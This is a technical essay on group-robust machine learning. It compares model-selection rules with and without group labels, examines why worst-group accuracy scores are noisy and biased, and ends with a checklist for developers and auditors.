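A partly labelled validation set is a useful compromise. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) labelled a varying share of the minority validation examples and ranked candidate models by a mixture of average and worst-group accuracy. All the methods tested improved as the share of labels rose.

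### No, partial or complete knowledge of the groups

Gourabathina and colleagues compared MARLA, their own method for correcting a trained model's outputs, with 24 baselines on seven datasets. They chose the final models in three ways:

- With no knowledge of the groups, they used worst-class accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever label the model predicts least well.
- With partial knowledge, they used the worst accuracy among groups defined by one known attribute, such as race, and then tested the model on a wider set of groups, such as combinations of race and gender.
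- With complete knowledge, they used the worst accuracy among all the groups in the final test.

The table gives worst-group accuracy with no knowledge, followed by complete knowledge. ERM's figures are for no knowledge.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | Just Train Twice | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 93.3% | 88.7% / 88.9% | 67.2% / 90.2% | 94.2% / 95.0% |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1% | 38.3% / 76.2% | 72.1% / 71.9% | 78.2% / 79.0% |
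| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 75.5% / 75.5% | 71.2% / 86.7% | 90.1% / 90.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 60.2% / 62.2% | 48.3% / 81.1% | 82.8% / 85.0% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 62.9% / 68.7% | 51.0% / 69.3% | 71.6% / 72.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 48.2% / 63.0% | 65.1% / 72.6% | 69.7% / 69.6% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 50.2% / 50.2% | 60.4% / 60.4% | 75.3% / 75.2% |

Without group labels on the validation set, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy falls from 81.1% to 48.3% on CelebA and from 86.7% to 71.2% on Waterbirds, and that of CVaR training falls from 76.2% to 38.3% on MIMIC-IV. Both methods then do worse than ERM on four of the seven datasets.

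However, the comparison for Just Train Twice is not like for like. Its higher scores on CelebA and Waterbirds come from the paper by Liu and colleagues, while the lower ones match results in *Change is Hard* (2023), for which Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets with their own code and hyperparameter searches. When Yang and colleagues chose models by worst-class accuracy instead of using group labels in the validation set, worst-group accuracy fell by less than two points on average. One method could still lose much more than the average, but differences in training probably explain part of the 33-point gap on CelebA. The cases with no loss are also weak evidence. On CheXpert, for example, both figures for Just Train Twice are identical to a result that Yang and colleagues obtained without group labels, so the table may report one experiment twice.

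The fall on MIMIC-IV is better evidence, because Gourabathina and colleagues ran CVaR themselves and changed only the rule for choosing among the same training runs. But average accuracy fell too, from 80.0% to 54.8%, probably because the selection rule, worst-class accuracy, conflicts with the final score. About 20% of the test patients were readmitted within 30 days, which appears to be the outcome the models predict. A model that predicted no readmissions would therefore be right for 80% of patients, the same as ERM's average accuracy. Worst-class accuracy gives such a model zero, so it favours models that find some of the readmitted patients but raise many false alarms. The final score penalises those false alarms heavily because its groups depend only on race and gender.

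MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy in six of the nine partial-knowledge settings. Some other results are hard to interpret. On GRACE, Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, scored 92.3% with no labels, 52.3% with age labels and 88.3% with complete labels. Labels that affect only the choice of model should not produce this pattern. The partial-knowledge results came from separate experiments, so something other than the labels may have differed.

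All these results are averages of three runs and come from a team that proposes one of the methods. The team ran the baselines itself on GRACE and MIMIC-IV, but took many of the image and text results from other papers. It seems to have made at least one copying error, because an appendix table swaps group DRO's scores on CivilComments and MultiNLI.

Other comparisons conflict on which method is best. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports that its method had the highest worst-group accuracy among methods that use no group labels, and also beat Just Train Twice. When Gourabathina and colleagues tested Evidential Alignment without labels, it scored 48.4% on CivilComments, well below ERM. Each team found its own method superior, so a developer should give more weight to comparisons by people with no method to promote.

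When Yang and colleagues used no group labels at any stage, average worst-group accuracy over their 12 datasets was 59.9% for ERM, 57.8% for CVaR and 60.1% for Just Train Twice. Drawing equal numbers of examples from each class gave 64.3%, and retraining only the last layer on class-balanced data gave 66.1%. Balancing the classes is simple, so it is worth trying before the more elaborate methods. The gains were mostly on datasets with spurious features or rare classes. No method made much progress when a group's attribute was merely rare, or absent from the training data.

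### When accuracy is the wrong score

On GRACE, ERM scored 93.3% when no group labels were available, beating 13 of the 15 other methods. The exceptions were MARLA and a method that used group-labelled validation data anyway. This ranking is weak evidence for ERM, because the model did little more than predict that every patient would survive. Only 3.9% of the test patients died in hospital, and ERM identified 2.3% of those deaths.

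The additional clinical results in the paper's appendix reverse the ranking. MARLA's accuracy for the worst group by age and sex was 81.6%, against 92.5% for ERM, because MARLA raised more false alarms. (The main table gives MARLA 94.2%, which is inconsistent with the appendix.) MARLA identified 78.1% of the deaths and correctly predicted survival for 91.3% of the patients who lived. When the groups are also split by outcome, the worst-group accuracy is 72.2% for MARLA and 1.3% for ERM. If an outcome is rare, a developer should therefore include it in the definition of the groups, as in Waterbirds.

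A model with high worst-group accuracy can still produce many false alarms. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct. Yang and colleagues found that on representative datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. In one set of results for predicting death from clinical notes, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 18.7% to 72.6%, but precision fell from 63.1% to 25.7%, so about three in four of its predicted deaths were wrong. These false alarms may be acceptable if a warning only prompts an extra check by a nurse, but they could do serious harm if it leads to an unnecessary operation.

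### Choosing among candidates without group labels

Yang and colleagues tested several rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost, compared with stopping at the point that turned out best on the test set.

| Rule | Average of six datasets | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
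| Highest average of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Highest AUC | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |

Choosing by worst-class accuracy lost 2.4 points on average over all 12 datasets, and at most 6.9. These figures slightly overstate the losses, because the best stopping point on the test set is partly luck. Choosing the model with the smallest gap between classes is riskier, because a model that is equally bad at every class has no gap. This rule lost 27.2 points on NICO++, a set of photographs with 60 classes.

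Worst-class accuracy works well when the badly served group accounts for a large share of the errors in one class. It can mislead when the group is a small part of every class. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of each of two classes. In each class, model A is right for 95% of the majority and 40% of the minority, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5%. Model B is right for 90% of the majority and 75% of the minority, which gives 88.5%. Selecting by worst-class accuracy would favour A, although B is 35 percentage points more accurate on the minority.

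Held-out CVaR can detect this kind of failure because, apart from sampling error, no group above the size floor can have an average loss higher than the CVaR. The developer calculates each candidate's CVaR on the validation examples and picks the candidate with the lowest. The loss must be a surrogate such as log loss, because CVaR of 0-1 loss ranks models by their overall error.

This rule is weak because a model can lower its CVaR by being less confident. Suppose two models are wrong about the same 10% of people. One gives these people's true labels a probability of 1%, a log loss of 4.61, and the other gives them 30%, a log loss of 1.20. At a floor of 10%, the less confident model has a much lower CVaR, even though the two give identical answers. Its CVaR would still be lower if it were wrong about 12% of people. Adjusting every candidate's overall confidence to fit the validation data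 before comparing them should reduce this problem. Mislabelled examples and very low floors also distort the rule, as they do training.

Another option is to guess the groups. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) sorts the validation examples into the clusters it found in the training data and selects the model with the highest worst-cluster accuracy. The paper reports that this works well in its experiments. But if the clusters miss a real group, they miss it in both training and validation, so worst-cluster accuracy can be high even when the model does badly on that group.

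I would use worst-class accuracy as the default for classification and held-out CVaR as a second check. If the best model differs between the two measures, the developer can recheck the labels of the examples with the highest losses.

A good selection method cannot make up for a poor set of candidate models. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) tested a training objective that mixes the average loss with a smoothed version of the single highest loss. It used group labels to choose the mixture by worst-group validation accuracy, but chose the stopping point by average loss. The selected model had an average accuracy of 89.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 18.5%.

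### Measurement error in worst-group scores

A small group usually has few test examples, so its measured accuracy is imprecise. If a model is right on 80% of 50 test examples, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of models for retinal images, skips comparisons when a group has fewer than ten examples. This is a sensible precaution, but with ten examples the margin is still about 25 points.

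Taking the worst of many such estimates adds a bias. Write a_g for the true accuracy in group g and â_g for the measured accuracy. Each measurement is right on average, but

E[ min over g of â_g ] ≤ min over g of a_g

The lowest group score is never higher than the score of the truly worst group, and it is lower whenever an unlucky sample gives another group a lower score. The worst-group score therefore makes a model look worse than it is, and the effect grows with the number of groups. The table shows the average worst-group score when every group's true accuracy is 80%.

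| Number of groups | 50 test examples per group | 500 test examples per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 74% | 78% |
| 10 | 71% | 77% |
| 100 | 65% | 75% |

Results on NICO++ show how to estimate how much of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy is due to chance. Yang and colleagues tested on about 350 groups, one for each combination of object and setting, with 50 images per group. In one set of results, ERM had an average accuracy of 84.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 37.6%. If every group had a true accuracy of 84.5%, the worst group's score would still be about 68% on average, so chance could account for only about 16 points of the 47-point gap.

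A developer can avoid the bias by splitting the test data in two, finding the worst group in one half and measuring its accuracy in the other. The selected group may not actually be the worst, but the second measurement of its accuracy is unbiased.

Repeating the training does not solve the problem, because the "±" figures in most papers show how much results vary between runs, and the runs usually share the same test examples. With only three runs, a rough 95% interval for the mean also extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side. MARLA's lead of 0.9 points over ERM on GRACE is therefore well within the noise, since its standard deviation is 1.6 points. CVaR's fall on MIMIC-IV is larger than the noise, even though its interval without labels runs from about 10% to 67%.

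Noise also makes it harder to tune a model for its worst group. Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Shaky Prepend*, simulated a problem in which the model with the lowest total loss was not the best for the worst group. With 26,000 training points, tuning for the worst group lowered that group's loss. With 260, it became unreliable, and for the sleeping-experts method it left the worst group with a higher loss than tuning for total loss did. The researchers recommend tuning for the worst group only when there is enough validation data.

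*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found a similar pattern on images. When there were many groups, choosing the model with the best average accuracy on its three worst groups gave higher worst-group test accuracy than choosing by the single worst group. In the most diverse setting described, even overall accuracy was a slightly better guide than the single worst group. This is consistent with the large losses Yang and colleagues found when choosing by overall accuracy. Overall accuracy ignores small groups, but a worst-group score from a handful of examples is mostly noise, so the better choice depends on how much data each group has.

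### A checklist for a developer or auditor

1. **Set the size floor before training.** Write down the smallest share of the population that needs protection, and whether the outcome may help define a group. Then check that the test set is large enough. Measuring an accuracy of 80% to within five points takes about 246 examples from the group, so a floor of 5% requires about 4,900 test examples in total.

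2. **Look for badly served groups after training.** Search data that the model has not seen, using recorded features, clusters and the examples with the highest losses, and confirm each finding on fresh data. If the search covers many groups, allow for the number of comparisons. For ten groups of 50 people, a margin that holds for all of them at once is about 16 points instead of 11.

3. **Record which group labels were available at each stage.** List them separately for training, setting hyperparameters, stopping and the final test. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) gives a good example. The researchers found a group of images on which a model did poorly and suspected that pacemakers were part of the cause. They used membership of the discovered group for training and tuning, and kept the pacemaker labels for the final test. An auditor should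 also ask how often the developer consulted the test set, because repeated choices based on the same data gradually fit its peculiarities.

4. **Compare the model with ERM on the same test examples.** Give ERM the same architecture and as many tuning runs, and include a class-balanced version. Then count the examples on which only one of the two models is right. Suppose that in a group of 50, the new model corrects nine of ERM's mistakes and makes three new ones. Its accuracy is 12 points higher, but if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time.

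5. **Check for harm to other groups.** Report the change from ERM for every known or discovered group, with its margin of error, as well as the change in average accuracy and false alarms. A group left out of the training objective can end up worse off than under ERM, so an improvement in the worst score is not enough. Decide before seeing the results how large a loss for any other group would be acceptable.
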